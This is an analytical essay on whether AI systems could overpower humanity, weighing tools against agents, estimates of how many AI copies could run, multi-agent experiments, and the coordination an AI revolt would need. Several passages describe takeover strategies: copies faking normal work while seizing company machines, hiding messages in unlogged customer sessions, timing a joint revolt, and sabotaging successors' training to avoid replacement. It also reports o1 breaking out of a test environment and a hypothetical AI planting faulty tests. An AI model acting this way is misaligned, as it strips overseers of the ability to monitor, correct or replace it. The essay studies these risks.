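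Gwern also argues that agents will be more intelligent than tools, because a system that can act can choose what to learn from. Suppose a program has to find the temperature, between 0 and 1,000 degrees, at which a material fails. If someone else supplies test results at random temperatures, the program needs on the order of a thousand to locate the failure point to within a degree, but it needs only ten if it can choose each temperature after seeing the last result, because it can then halve the range every time. Similarly, the Go program AlphaGo first learned to predict the moves of human players, but it became superhuman by playing games itself and exploring positions that no human game contained.

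This argument supports a modest kind of agency better than a dangerous one, because a system that picks its own experiments is still far from one that seeks power. Barak has also replied that tools and agents specialise more than they compete. On this view, nearly all computing power goes into training a large static model that only predicts text, and a thin extra layer makes it useful as a chatbot or an agent. This described the models of 2022 well, but developers have since used a much larger share of their computing power to train models to carry out tasks, which is closer to what Gwern expected.

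Two shorter pieces describe other ways a tool could become an agent. *Tools want to become agents* describes a scenario in which an owner asks a tool how best to use their resources to achieve a goal. The tool is one of those resources, and perhaps the most effective, so the best plan may be to put it in charge. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the website for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that developers cannot make an AI docile just by wanting it to be. Its example is OpenAI's o1 model, which broke out of its test environment to fix some faulty tests. The page also notes that developers are deliberately building agents because their customers want them.

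Gwern has turned out to be right on the commercial question, as the software projects described below show. This weakens Barak and Edelman's argument less than Drexler's or Karnofsky's, because an agent with a bounded task still counts as short-term AI. Barak and Edelman also give reasons to expect that agents' tasks will stay bounded. If a system receives a reward only at the end of a long series of steps, and each step has a 1% chance of leading to a dead end, then 37% of attempts will reach the reward when the series has a hundred steps, but only one in 23,000 will when it has a thousand. This makes it hard to train systems for very long goals, so they expect developers to train mostly on short ones.

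Barak and Edelman also think that an AI trained on one task at a time will not sacrifice the current task for later ones. Suppose a programming AI is rewarded whenever its code passes a test, and that once deployed it also writes its own tests. It could accept a failure now to plant a faulty test that makes all its future work easy to pass. They expect it not to, because its training never rewarded it for its total across tasks. But customers will pay more for an agent that can do a month's work than for one that can do an hour's, so developers have a strong incentive to work out how to train AIs on long tasks. In a footnote, Barak and Edelman accept that even short training episodes could produce long-term goals by accident, though they expect preventing this to be easier than giving a long-term AI the right goals.

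### Human power and human biology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, make a more general argument in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They think people who worry about AI should focus on power, meaning the ability to change one's surroundings, rather than intelligence. Human biology has changed very little since prehistoric times, yet people can now alter the planet's climate. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that technology has already made modern humans superintelligent compared with their ancestors. They regard AI as one more such technology and see no useful sense in which it is "more intelligent than people acting with the help of AI".

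They make an exception for chess. A human who works with a chess program can hardly do better than play the moves it suggests, because people can't calculate fast enough to improve on them. But they think few real tasks depend on speed like this. Where one does, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, people automate the fast part and stay in charge of the rest. In a slide presentation also called *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan contrasts the computational limits that hold people back in chess with other limits, such as missing knowledge in medical research, which more calculation would not by itself supply. They therefore expect AI to far outperform people at relatively few tasks, and have offered predictions about forecasting and persuasion as a test.

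oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), objects that the main claim is true by construction. If the human side is defined as a human plus AI, every improvement in AI automatically counts for the humans. The essay also gives a counterexample to the idea that machines pull far ahead only where speed matters. Human methods for predicting the structures of proteins levelled off at about 40% accuracy, and the AI system AlphaFold then reached about 90%.

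The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that wrote *AI 2027*, replied to Narayanan and Kapoor in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. The group compares their doubts about intelligence to a 2017 joke paper that uses similar reasoning to argue that no machine could be larger than a human. A jumbo jet is larger than a person, even though it is hard to say whether a long, thin snake is, and even though a person standing on a train is in some sense larger than the train. In the same way, Mozart was certainly cleverer than a tree shrew, even though nobody can say whether he was cleverer than Einstein.

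The AI Futures Project also sees no reason why the limit of possible performance should lie at the human level. Larger populations keep producing better record-holders, and better methods and equipment raise the record further. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), Joe Carlsmith argues that even in groups and with technology, human thinking depends on a brain with a fixed supply of cells and energy, slow signals, and a limited capacity to take in and give out information. Better tools don't remove that last limit, because people can still read the output only so fast.

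Narayanan and Kapoor answered in their newsletter that this reply misses their point. They never claimed that human ability is fixed. According to AI as Normal Technology, people owe their abilities to their mastery of tools, including AI, so an advance in AI will often improve both sides of the comparison.

Both sides therefore agree that the human level changes with the tools people have, but they don't make clear which AI those people are using. If the opposing AI is no better than the one helping people, Narayanan and Kapoor are probably right that it can't be far ahead of them. But a dangerous AI might be a newer system that people can't yet use as a tool, or it might be the same system they rely on for help. In either case, its improvements would add nothing to the human side.

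### Whether the human still adds anything

In principle, a person with an AI should always do at least as well as the AI alone, because the person can copy its answer. Gwern argues similarly that an agent should always do at least as well as a tool, because the agent can choose not to act. Both arguments describe potential performance in Steiner's sense, but people often fall short of it by ignoring the AI when it is right or trusting it when it is wrong.

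Chess has the longest record of people competing with software help. After losing to IBM's computer Deep Blue in 1997, Kasparov promoted "advanced chess", in which each player could consult a program. In 1998, he beat Veselin Topalov 4–0 at rapid chess without computers. A month later, in the first advanced chess match, they drew 3–3. Gwern describes how the human role then shrank. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to avoid blunders. Later, players who were not grandmasters let programs do most of the playing and won by choosing well among their suggestions. From about 2007, human errors, including clicks on the wrong square, increasingly decided games. People now contribute mainly by preparing openings.

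Estimates of when humans stopped contributing vary. oliviahelens puts it at around 2013, while Barak and Edelman say only that human teams regularly beat engines in the 1990s and 2000s, and that no major tournament of this kind seems to have taken place since AlphaZero. By either account, people still added something for 10 to 16 years after a machine beat the world champion. Chess may overstate how completely humans become redundant, since its rules already define what counts as winning. But it shows that the period when people and machines perform best together can end.

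Other tasks gave mixed results even before today's models. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than the better of the person or the AI alone by 0.23 standard deviations. In one experiment, people detected fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy, the AI with 73%, and the two together with 69%. In another, people identified birds in photographs with 81% accuracy, the AI with 73%, and the two together with 90%. In general, combining the two helped when the person was better than the AI and hurt when the AI was better. The AI in these experiments is now outdated, but the pattern is a bad sign for human contributions as AI improves.

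Later studies have mostly tested whether AI helps people, rather than whether people help AI. In *The Cybernetic Teammate* (2025), Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave product-development problems to 776 professionals at Procter & Gamble. Individuals with AI produced work about as good as that of pairs without it. METR, an organisation that measures AI abilities, found in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025) that 16 experienced programmers took 19% longer when they were allowed to use AI, although they believed it had made them faster. METR tried to repeat the work with newer tools, but reported in early 2026 that the comparison was unreliable because many programmers no longer wanted to do tasks without AI. It still thought it likely that AI now sped them up.

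The best recent evidence from medicine is a Swedish trial of breast-cancer screening with about 106,000 women. In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening...* (January 2026), Gommers and colleagues compared AI-supported screening with the usual practice of having two radiologists read each scan. In the AI-supported group, AI first rated each scan's risk, then one radiologist read most scans and two read those with the highest risk. Screening detected 80.5% of cancers in this group, against 73.8% in the other, with no increase in false alarms. Cancers that appeared between screenings were 12% less common with AI support, a difference that could be due to chance. An earlier analysis had found that the system reduced radiologists' reading work by 44%, according to ecancer's January 2026 report on the full results.

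The trial is strong evidence that people with tools can outperform people without them, even with less human labour. It doesn't show that the radiologists were still necessary, because no group of women had their scans read by AI alone. Narayanan notes that forecasters expect radiology jobs to grow for decades, even though nobody has identified a skill at which radiologists beat AI. The growth may reflect the parts of the job other than reading scans, or rules about who can sign the report, and neither would mean that radiologists read scans better than AI.

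The examples from software are more extreme. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Jarred Sumner, July 2026) describes moving Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code, to another programming language. The original had about 535,000 lines, and one engineer supervising Claude moved it in 11 days. GitHub rebuilt the software that runs its Copilot agent as more than 800,000 lines of code in about three and a half months. One engineer did most of this with a team's support, according to *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, November 2026). That engineer put the AI bill at about $120,000 and estimated that the job would once have taken a whole team a year or two.

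In one way, these projects fit the tools argument, since one person decided what to build and got the output of a large team, and other people can buy the same help. But the tools were agents that chose most of the steps themselves, on the kind of large, one-off task that non-agentic tools would mostly do in the world Grace sketched. Supervision was also necessarily limited, because an engineer would have to read about 100 lines a minute without a break to get through 535,000 lines in 11 eight-hour days. A rewrite is unusually easy to check by other means, since the new program should behave like the old one. In Barak and Edelman's terms it is therefore a short-term task despite its size, and it is weak evidence about whether one person could supervise agents running a company or a war.

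### What the argument needs from the tools

People with tools can match an AI agent only while the tools stay close to agents in ability, deserve people's trust, and don't become agents with aims of their own.

How close people's tools stay to the best AI agents depends mostly on delay. Suppose the best agents' ability, on some useful measure, doubles every *d* months, and people get equally good tools *m* months later. The agents will then be ahead by a factor of 2^(m/d). If ability doubles every six months, a six-month delay means a twofold lead, and a two-year delay means a sixteenfold one. The lead does not grow if the delay is constant, which supports the tools argument. But delays differ between organisations. A software company may have the newest system within days, while a hospital or a water utility may wait years, and an AI could choose to deal with the organisations that are furthest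 behind.

Trust matters less where people can check the work. Barak and Edelman point out that verifying an answer is generally easier than finding it. Students can learn quantum mechanics in a few years, though it took many generations of scientists to discover. Similarly, an engineer can use an untrustworthy AI to write a program if good tests exist. Strategic advice is much harder to check, and an adviser can mislead without stating anything false. Gwern cites the researcher Stuart Armstrong's warning that a tool's summary of a plan may leave out the drawback people would care about most. This complicates the comparison between the two firms, because the human chief executive needs AI advice most on the long-term questions where good advice is hardest to tell from bad.

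Tools are unlikely to remain free of all agency, given how much people will pay for agents. The important condition is that the agents people use keep to bounded tasks. Barak and Edelman hope that developers could even extract useful short-term parts from a long-term system, much as programmers used ideas from AlphaZero to improve the more conventional chess program Stockfish. If that works, every advance towards a dangerous agent would also give people a better tool. If it does not, people will be able to use the most capable systems only by trusting them with long projects, and it will be hard to say in advance whether those systems belong on the human side or the AI side.

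## Counting the AI side as many copies

Once a developer has trained an AI system, it can run more copies, even a million, by paying for more computing power. If humanity is strong because it has many members, AI could become strong in the same way. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made this argument in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), a few months before Grace's essay.

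Karnofsky assumes only that AI systems can do whatever a person can do when working remotely from a computer. He sets aside the possibility, described by Bostrom and others, of a superintelligence that could break into computers across the world or invent overwhelming weapons. Enough of these systems, acting together against humanity, could outnumber people and gather more resources, even if none was cleverer than the cleverest people. Karnofsky compares them to a huge population of skilled humans on another planet trying to bring down civilisation over the internet. The essay simply assumes that the systems would act together, which is open to doubt for other reasons.

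### The calculation for 2036

The essay's footnotes contain the arithmetic. Suppose that training a system takes *C* operations and that running one copy takes *r* operations per second. A year has about 31.5 million seconds, so the same amount of computing could run

copies for a year = C / (r × 31,500,000)

Karnofsky fills this in as follows:

1. Training takes 10³⁰ operations.
2. Running one copy takes 10¹⁴ operations per second.
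3. The computing that went into training could therefore run one copy for 10³⁰ / 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds.
4. That is about 317 million years, or 317 million copies for one year each.
5. The world has about 5 billion people of working age (65% of 7.9 billion), so the copies equal about 6% of them. Karnofsky gives the range as 5 to 10%.

The 317 million copies would outnumber the US armed forces, including reserves, by more than a hundred to one. This figure is also directly relevant to Grace's Manhattan Project estimate, since that many copies could staff the project three thousand times over, at least for the non-manual work.

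The figure understates the copies' working hours, because they need no sleep. A copy that runs all week works 168 hours, compared with 40 for a full-time employee, so 317 million copies would work as many hours as 1.3 billion people. The calculation also gives total years of running time, so the number of copies that could run at once depends on how long training took. If training took three months instead of a year, the same machines could run four times as many copies at once.

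Karnofsky took the inputs from a report by Ajeya Cotra, which estimated the computing needs of advanced AI partly from comparisons with the brain. The inputs are uncertain and describe a system that arrives in about 2036. Karnofsky assumes that running it takes a tenth of the computing in Cotra's central estimate, and that training it takes ten times the computing Cotra expected to be available by then. Cotra's central figures for those two quantities would give about 3 million copies, a hundredth of Karnofsky's estimate. But Karnofsky points out that Cotra's central assumptions as a whole would give more copies than his estimate, because under them the system arrives later and takes far more computing to train.

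In the essay, the copies could earn money to rent more hardware and look for ways to run more copies on the hardware they had, which might soon bring their number into the billions. If people tried to switch off the servers, Karnofsky argues, the systems could persuade or pay human allies to rent property and servers for them, or could fake the signs of normal work while using a company's machines for their own purposes. Keeping the number of AI systems low would not remove the danger either, since a single system that broke into enough servers could start copying itself. The relevant number in this scenario is how many copies the world's hardware could run, even if people have chosen to run few.

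### The same calculation with current figures

Epoch AI puts the largest known training run, for the model Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. A forum post, *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, estimates 1.3 × 10²⁷ for a frontier model of 2026, probably Anthropic's Mythos 5. Karnofsky assumed almost 800 times as many operations as this second estimate.

Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, published in October 2025, estimates that GPT-5 needs 100 to 600 billion operations for each token (a word or part of a word). At 35 tokens per second, a copy would need roughly 10¹³ operations per second. Dividing 1.3 × 10²⁷ operations by that rate gives 1.3 × 10¹⁴ seconds of running time for one copy, equivalent to running about 4 million copies for a year.

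This is probably too many, because it combines the computing used to train one model with the computing needed to run another model that may well be smaller. A rule of thumb that avoids this mismatch is that training takes about six operations per token for each parameter (adjustable number) the model uses, and running takes about two. The computing that trained a model could therefore generate about three times as many tokens as the model read in training, whatever its size. If a model read 100 trillion tokens, the same computing could generate 300 trillion. A copy that writes 35 tokens per second writes 1.1 billion a year, so that would be enough for about 270,000 copies running for a year.

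Karnofsky's method therefore gives somewhere between a few hundred thousand and a few million copies today, less than a tenth of 1% of the world's working-age population. Including the computing needed for reading would lower this figure, since agents usually read far more than they write. Epoch AI reports that the computing used in training runs has grown fivefold a year since 2020. If that continues, training runs will reach 10³⁰ operations in about 2030. Before then, developers may build systems that can do most remote work. The first population of such systems would then be much smaller than Karnofsky's, because less computing would have gone into training them.

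The computing used for one training run is no longer a good measure of what a developer could run, however, because developers now have enormous numbers of chips for serving customers. *Counting AGIs*, a 2024 post, proposes dividing all the computing available for running AI by the amount one system needs. The result depends on whose chips one counts. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* puts the world's stock at the equivalent of more than 15 million Nvidia H100 chips. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI was using the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025, Anthropic about 1.2 million and SpaceXAI about 0.6 million.

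Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, used forecast shipments of high-bandwidth memory, the component that limits chip production, to estimate how many agents the chips produced from 2025 to 2027 could run. Epoch AI's research listing, *Economic impact of AI*, gives the result for the best models as 33 to 171 million agents at once. Running nonstop, these would work as many hours as 140 to 700 million full-time employees. The same chips could run about 1.9 billion agents on DeepSeek V4 Pro, a cheaper model. Some of the chips will start work later because data centres take time to build.

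| Estimate | Hardware counted | Copies or workers |
|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky, for about 2036 | The computing used for one training run | 317 million copies for a year |
| The same method with 2026 figures | The computing used for one training run | About 0.3 to 4 million copies for a year |
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | OpenAI's chips for running models | 7 million human-equivalent workers (0.4 to 300 million) |
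| Li and Bye, October 2026, best models | Chips produced from 2025 to 2027 | 33 to 171 million agents at once |
| Li and Bye, cheaper model | Chips produced from 2025 to 2027 | 1.9 billion agents at once |

Karnofsky's estimate of hundreds of millions of copies looks roughly right for the world's hardware within the next few years, but much too high for what any one developer could run with its training budget. The models in these estimates also can't yet do everything Karnofsky assumed.

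### What moves the answer most

For any given set of chips, the most uncertain step is turning the machine's output into human work. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI's models produced about 19 trillion tokens a day and tried several conversions:

- People think at about 380 words a minute, or 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day. At that rate, OpenAI had 80 million digital workers.
- In METR's tests on software tasks, GPT-5 used 100,000 to 1 million tokens to do what takes a person an hour. That gives 2.4 to 24 million workers.
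- If a worker needs as much computing as a human brain, at 10¹⁵ operations per second, OpenAI's chips could support only about 100,000.

The highest figure is 800 times the lowest, although all describe the same company at the same time. By comparison, GPT-5's operations per token are uncertain by a factor of six. Epoch AI settled on 7 million by combining the first two methods. The estimate covers only tasks the models could already do, so it does not mean they could have replaced 7 million people.

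The number of copies that can run at once also depends on the length of the work, because an agent on a long job has to keep more text in memory. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimated how much text an open model, Kimi K2.6, could produce on all of Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 chips at the end of 2025. With 8,000 tokens to read for every 1,000 written, the chips could produce 20 billion tokens per second, but with 128,000 to read they could produce only 500 million. At 35 tokens per second per session, that is enough for 570 million sessions in the first case and 14 million in the second. The lower figure is more relevant to a contest for power, which would involve long and complicated work.

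These estimates also go out of date quickly. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, reports that the world's capacity to run agents grew much faster than its raw computing capacity, which grew 2.6-fold. Epoch AI's list also includes an estimate that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen 13-fold a year since 2023. A developer can use such savings to run more copies or better ones, so the number of copies of the best systems may grow far more slowly than the number at a fixed level of performance.

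Most copies also work for customers. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20 to 30% of the world's AI computing in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*. Li and Bye warn that demand might not grow fast enough to keep all the agents busy. Epoch AI instead expected a shortage of computing, based on the Kimi calculation, because token use seemed to be growing about tenfold a year while capacity grew only 3.4-fold. Either way, people decide what nearly all of these copies do, at least at first.

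### What copies gain over a human group

In a group of a million people, only one is the best at a given task, but every copy of an AI system is as good as the original. A developer with one excellent AI engineer can therefore have a hundred thousand of them. Bostrom imagined MegaEarth to get huge numbers of living Newtons and Einsteins, but a developer that had built one system of that quality would need only enough chips to run the copies.

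A firm that wants a thousand more engineers has to find them, pay them and wait while they learn how the firm works. A developer with spare chips can start a thousand copies of an AI model in minutes, give them all the same documents to read, and stop them when the job is done. It can therefore move all the copies from one problem to another faster than any ministry or company can move its human staff.

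Copies can also think faster than people. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, expects that by about 2027 the computers used to train a model will be able to run millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. He adds that the copies may have to wait for the physical world or for slower software. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* describes about a million copies thinking at 50 times human speed on 6% of a leading company's computing power. Their total thinking time would equal that of 50 million people, but they would be better at work that can't be divided. A month of human reasoning in which each step depends on the last would take a copy about 14 hours.

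Copies have a more limited advantage in sharing what they learn. Epoch AI suggests that if millions of digital workers could learn from their work and pool the results, they would build up knowledge much faster than people do. Copies can already exchange files without loss, but when one copy works out how to do something, the others do not automatically learn it. It can write instructions, which the others have to read each time they need them, or the developer can train the lesson into the next version of the model, which takes much longer. Skills that are hard to put into words would spread less easily than facts.

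### What copies lose

Copies of one model have the same training, so they tend to make the same mistakes. This makes averaging their estimates less useful. The error of the average of n members' estimates is σ√(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n), where σ is one member's error and ρ is the correlation between members' errors, so it grows as ρ rises. The table gives this error as a percentage of one member's error. The correlations in the table are illustrative, because the true value depends on the task and on how differently the developer instructs each copy.

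| Members | ρ = 0.1, a varied group of people | ρ = 0.6, similar copies | ρ = 0.9, nearly identical copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 10 | 44% | 80% | 95% |
| 100 | 33% | 78% | 95% |
| 1,000,000 | 32% | 77% | 95% |

If the copies' errors have a correlation of 0.6, a million copies are barely more accurate than ten. To match a hundred people whose errors have a correlation of 0.1, each copy would need a typical error of no more than 43% of a person's, however many copies there were. That would be hard for systems whose only advantage is supposed to be their number, though not for systems that are clearly better than people at the task.

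Correlated errors also make checking less effective. If each of two reviewers misses a certain kind of fault 10% of the time and their misses are independent, both miss it 1% of the time. If their misses have a correlation of ρ, the chance that both miss it is 0.1² + ρ × 0.1 × 0.9, which is 6.4% when ρ is 0.6. The second reviewer then catches about a third of the faults that the first missed, instead of nine tenths. Extra copies also don't fill gaps in ability. If a model has no chance of solving 30% of a set of problems and a 50% chance of solving each of the others, one attempt at each problem solves 35% of the set on average. Ten independent attempts at each solve almost 70%, and further attempts can't raise the share above 70%.

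Similarity between copies is an advantage, however, when every member of a group has to get something right. A thousand employees who judge a fraudulent email independently will almost never all ignore it. If a thousand copies were each 99% likely to ignore it and always reacted identically, they would all ignore it 99% of the time. In the other 1% of cases they would all be fooled, and people defending against a population of copies might hope to beat it that way.

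Developers can reduce the correlation by using several models or by giving copies different information. If they use several models, though, some will be weaker than the best one.

### Experiments with teams of agents

The population argument also assumes that many copies can combine their work. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) tested when they can by comparing single agents with teams in 260 combinations of model, task and team structure. They used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. In some teams the agents worked separately and a program joined their answers. In others the agents debated, reported to a coordinating agent, or did both. The table shows the range of results across the four kinds of team, relative to the single agent's average score.

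| Task | Single agent's average score | Change with a team |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% to +81% |
| Finding information on the web | 31.8% | −35% to +9% |
| Common office tasks | 62.9% | −11% to +6% |
| Fixing faults in software | 52.2% | −15% to −2% |
| Using a computer's command line | 34.4% | −19% to +2% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | −70% to −39% |

The two extremes match the difference between parallel and sequential work. In financial analysis, one agent could study regulatory news while another read company filings and a third looked at operations, and the coordinator then combined their findings. In Minecraft, a single agent could build a wall by looking up the recipe, placing the stone and crafting it. A team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check the inventory, and spent its effort on messages between agents, although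 the recipe took no time to look up and every agent could already see the inventory.

Averaged over all the tasks, teams did 0.3% worse than single agents. They generally did worse where a single agent already succeeded more than about 45% of the time. Kim and colleagues also report that teams of separate agents amplified errors 17.2 times, against 4.4 times for teams with a coordinator. These figures estimate the extra computing caused by coordination failures. The share of tasks that ended in failure rose by a factor of only about 1.1 to 1.3.

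The experiment put teams at a disadvantage that Karnofsky's copies would not have. Kim and colleagues gave teams and single agents the same total computing budget, so each member of a team had less to work with. That is the right comparison for a firm deciding how to spend a fixed sum. Karnofsky's copies would each bring their own computing, so a team of them might still outperform a single agent even if it wasted some. However, the teams in the experiment had at most four agents, and larger teams have more members' work to keep track of.

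*When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) looked at larger teams of agents building web applications. Its title refers to Fred Brooks's 1975 book, which argued that adding programmers to a late project makes it later. The number of tokens each agent used fell as the team grew to about eight. Beyond that, coordination overhead dominated, while the team's total use kept rising. Token counts don't measure the quality of the applications, and each agent in a bigger team may use fewer tokens because it has less to do. Still, the result suggests that a single software project of this size can't make good use of hundreds of agents.

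Nobody can safely extrapolate from eight agents to hundreds of millions. If every agent had to keep in touch with every other, a team of *n* would need n(n − 1)/2 connections, which is 28 for eight agents and about 450,000 for 950. Human organisations avoid this with managers, and copies could do the same. With ten subordinates per manager, 317 million copies would need about nine levels of management. Messages would pass through these levels much faster than through a human bureaucracy, though the copies at each level could still leave out or distort something. In July 2026 the economist Phil Trammell argued in a report on Epoch AI's list that even millions of virtual researchers might make limited progress, because someone has to divide up their work and put it back together.

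### The search by 950 Claude agents

In September 2026 Anthropic said that a much larger team, of about 950 agents running its model Claude, had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system. The system resembles CRISPR, the bacterial defence that biologists have adapted for editing genes. As of early October, nobody knew what the new system did.

The agents worked for about 20,000 hours in total, roughly what one person works in ten years, and finished in less than a day. Searching a database is close to an ideal parallel task because each agent can search a different part and rarely needs to know what the others are doing, and one success is enough. Shared blind spots do less harm here than in a forecast or a review, since a false lead wastes only the time it takes to check. All the agents might, however, overlook the same kind of enzyme.

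Other researchers soon disputed the credit for the discovery. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, called it "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude, according to CNN's *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (October 2026). He did not accuse anyone of deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic had said that it did not train Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team could not see them, The New York Times reported in *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (September 2026).

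If Mestre is right about the guidance, people chose where the 950 agents searched. The result would then be mainly an achievement of humans using tools, and would provide little evidence about what a population of AI systems could discover by itself. If the agents chose their own direction, the result is better evidence for Karnofsky's side. But if the two findings really are the same, scientists in Copenhagen had already made the discovery without the agents, so the result shows that the agents could search very quickly, not that they could find something humans couldn't.

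## Allowing for coordination and response on both sides

The hundreds of millions of AI copies Karnofsky describes would be a match for humanity only if they acted together, and people would have to act together to stop them. Each side could use only the strength it managed to coordinate in time.

Let *A* be the total capability of the AI systems and *H* that of the people, and let *a* and *h* be the shares that each side brings to bear before somebody wins. The AI side then has the upper hand when

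a × A > h × H

If the AI systems were ten times as capable as people, but only 5% of that capability went into the attempt, they would lose to people who mobilised 60% of theirs. The formula leaves out a great deal, such as who controls the power stations. But the shares mobilised, *a* and *h*, could each be almost zero or almost 100%, so they may matter as much as the total capabilities, *A* and *H*.

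Humanity has about 200 governments, some hostile to one another. AI systems are not united by default either. Rival companies train them, and one company's system has no obvious reason to care whether another's achieves its goals.

### What each side needs in order to act together

Nearly everyone shares the aim of keeping humanity alive and in charge. But people would disagree about whether a particular AI threatened that aim, and some would profit from the AI or be attached to it. In the July 2025 80,000 Hours interview *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, Karnofsky asks what would happen if 1% or 10% of people had an AI companion to which they were totally loyal. Two AI systems with different goals might agree only on getting people out of the way. That could be enough to start a revolt, but they would then have to settle how to divide what they gained.

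People can talk openly to almost anyone in the world, but they have to make decisions through meetings and parliaments. AI systems can exchange messages much faster, and *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* suggests in a footnote that they could open email accounts. They would have difficulty keeping their messages secret, because a developer can keep and search records of what its systems write. Karnofsky points out in the interview that many customers use AI under agreements that require all such records to be deleted, and that a system could probably work out which customers those are.

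Plotters also have to trust one another. If a plan needs five separately built systems to keep quiet, and each independently has a 90% chance of doing so, the chance that all five do is 0.9 to the power of 5, or 59%. For twenty systems it is 12%. Copies of one model, however, would probably nearly all keep quiet or nearly all talk, so a million copies might conspire more easily than twenty different systems. People who want to resist an AI have to trust one another too, and a government may suspect that a rival's call to switch systems off is a trick to get ahead. But people at least have treaties, courts and inspectors to help them.

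The last difficulty is timing, because a revolt that starts too early fails. Suppose that success would gain a system *G* compared with staying obedient, and that failure would cost it *L*, perhaps because its developer would retrain it. The system does better by joining only if the chance of success, *p*, satisfies

p > L / (G + L)

If failure would be as bad for an AI system as success would be good, its chance of success, *p*, has to be above 50% for an attempt to be worthwhile. Each system's chance depends on how many others join, so all of them might hold back for years and then act at nearly the same time. Karnofsky's essay compares this to civil wars, in which people mostly avoid hopeless attacks on the government until they see an opportunity to band together. People may see some warning signs but have little time to act on them.

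In the interview, Karnofsky adds that AI systems might not be able to wait, because their developers will soon replace them with newer models that may not share their goals. A system that could wait would only need to be as helpful as possible, and people would keep putting it in charge of more. A system that will soon be replaced has a motive to interfere with the training of its successors. Karnofsky thinks people should guard against that interference most at this stage.

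### Buterin's objection to *AI 2027*

Daniel Kokotajlo and several co-authors published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025. In one of its two endings, the fictional American company OpenBrain builds AI systems that deceive it. These systems make a deal with their Chinese counterparts, and the resulting system, Consensus-1, kills nearly everyone in 2030. Vitalik Buterin replied in an essay in July 2025. In *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, Kokotajlo (2025) reposted the essay and answered it passage by passage in the comments.

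Buterin expects slower progress than the scenario describes, but mostly sets that aside. He objects that the leading AI gains almost godlike powers while everyone else's defences stay roughly the same, even though the scenario also predicts cures for cancer and ageing by 2029. He argues that if the strongest AI can cover fields and forests with factories by 2030, the second-strongest can put sensors and air filters in people's buildings.

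Buterin roughly estimates that cleaner air might cut the transmission of infectious disease by a factor of 4, immediate test results that prompt people to stay at home by a factor of 3, and a modest boost to the immune system by a factor of 1.5. Combined, these would cut transmission by a factor of 18. A person with measles infects about 12 to 18 others where no one is immune, so even measles would roughly stop spreading. Buterin expects attackers to benefit first from AI that finds faults in software, but once everyone has it, developers can find the faults before they release a program. People could also use a slightly weaker AI of their own to check what a superhumanly persuasive AI told them.

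These defences don't have to stop an attack completely. An AI that already has a comfortable position may leave people alone if its attack has a good chance of partly failing. Defences therefore help by lowering *p*, even if nobody ever uses them.

Buterin sets three conditions. The police and other forces that protect people must not all answer to one AI. That AI must be unable to disable every country's defences at once, and it must not control public debate so completely that nobody wants to build defences.

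### Who would build the defences

Kokotajlo sees no contradiction in the scenario. The new technologies do arrive, but by then the leading companies have bought, joined or crushed their competitors, so nearly all the systems developing them work towards the same hostile aims. Another commenter, abramdemski, applies this to Buterin's tools. If the best AI systems were allied, they could fail to invent a defence that would block their takeover, or supply a poor version of it. Even having hundreds of AI companies might not help, abramdemski adds, because they would all train their systems with similar methods and data.

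Kokotajlo also thinks a six-month lead would probably be too much for the defenders to overcome, and would be more hopeful if several companies were within three months of the front. If ability doubles every six months, a six-month lead is only a twofold advantage. If it doubled every month, as it might while AI was rapidly improving itself, six months would be a 64-fold advantage and three months an eightfold one. Tom Davidson, who has written about how fast AI might speed up its own development, replied that six months seems tolerable because a takeover and building physical infrastructure would both take years. So how long a lead must be to be dangerous depends on whether the leader still has to build things. The leader might devise a cleverer plan in an afternoon, but building a robot army would take long enough to give the defenders time to catch up.

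A close competitor is no use to people if its AI is hostile too. Kokotajlo expects that making a system trustworthy would set a company back by more than three months, leaving careful companies too far behind. Even defences that survive an attack may not be enough to win. If France's electricity grid withstood every hacking attempt, France would still face the robot forces of the world's two largest economies.

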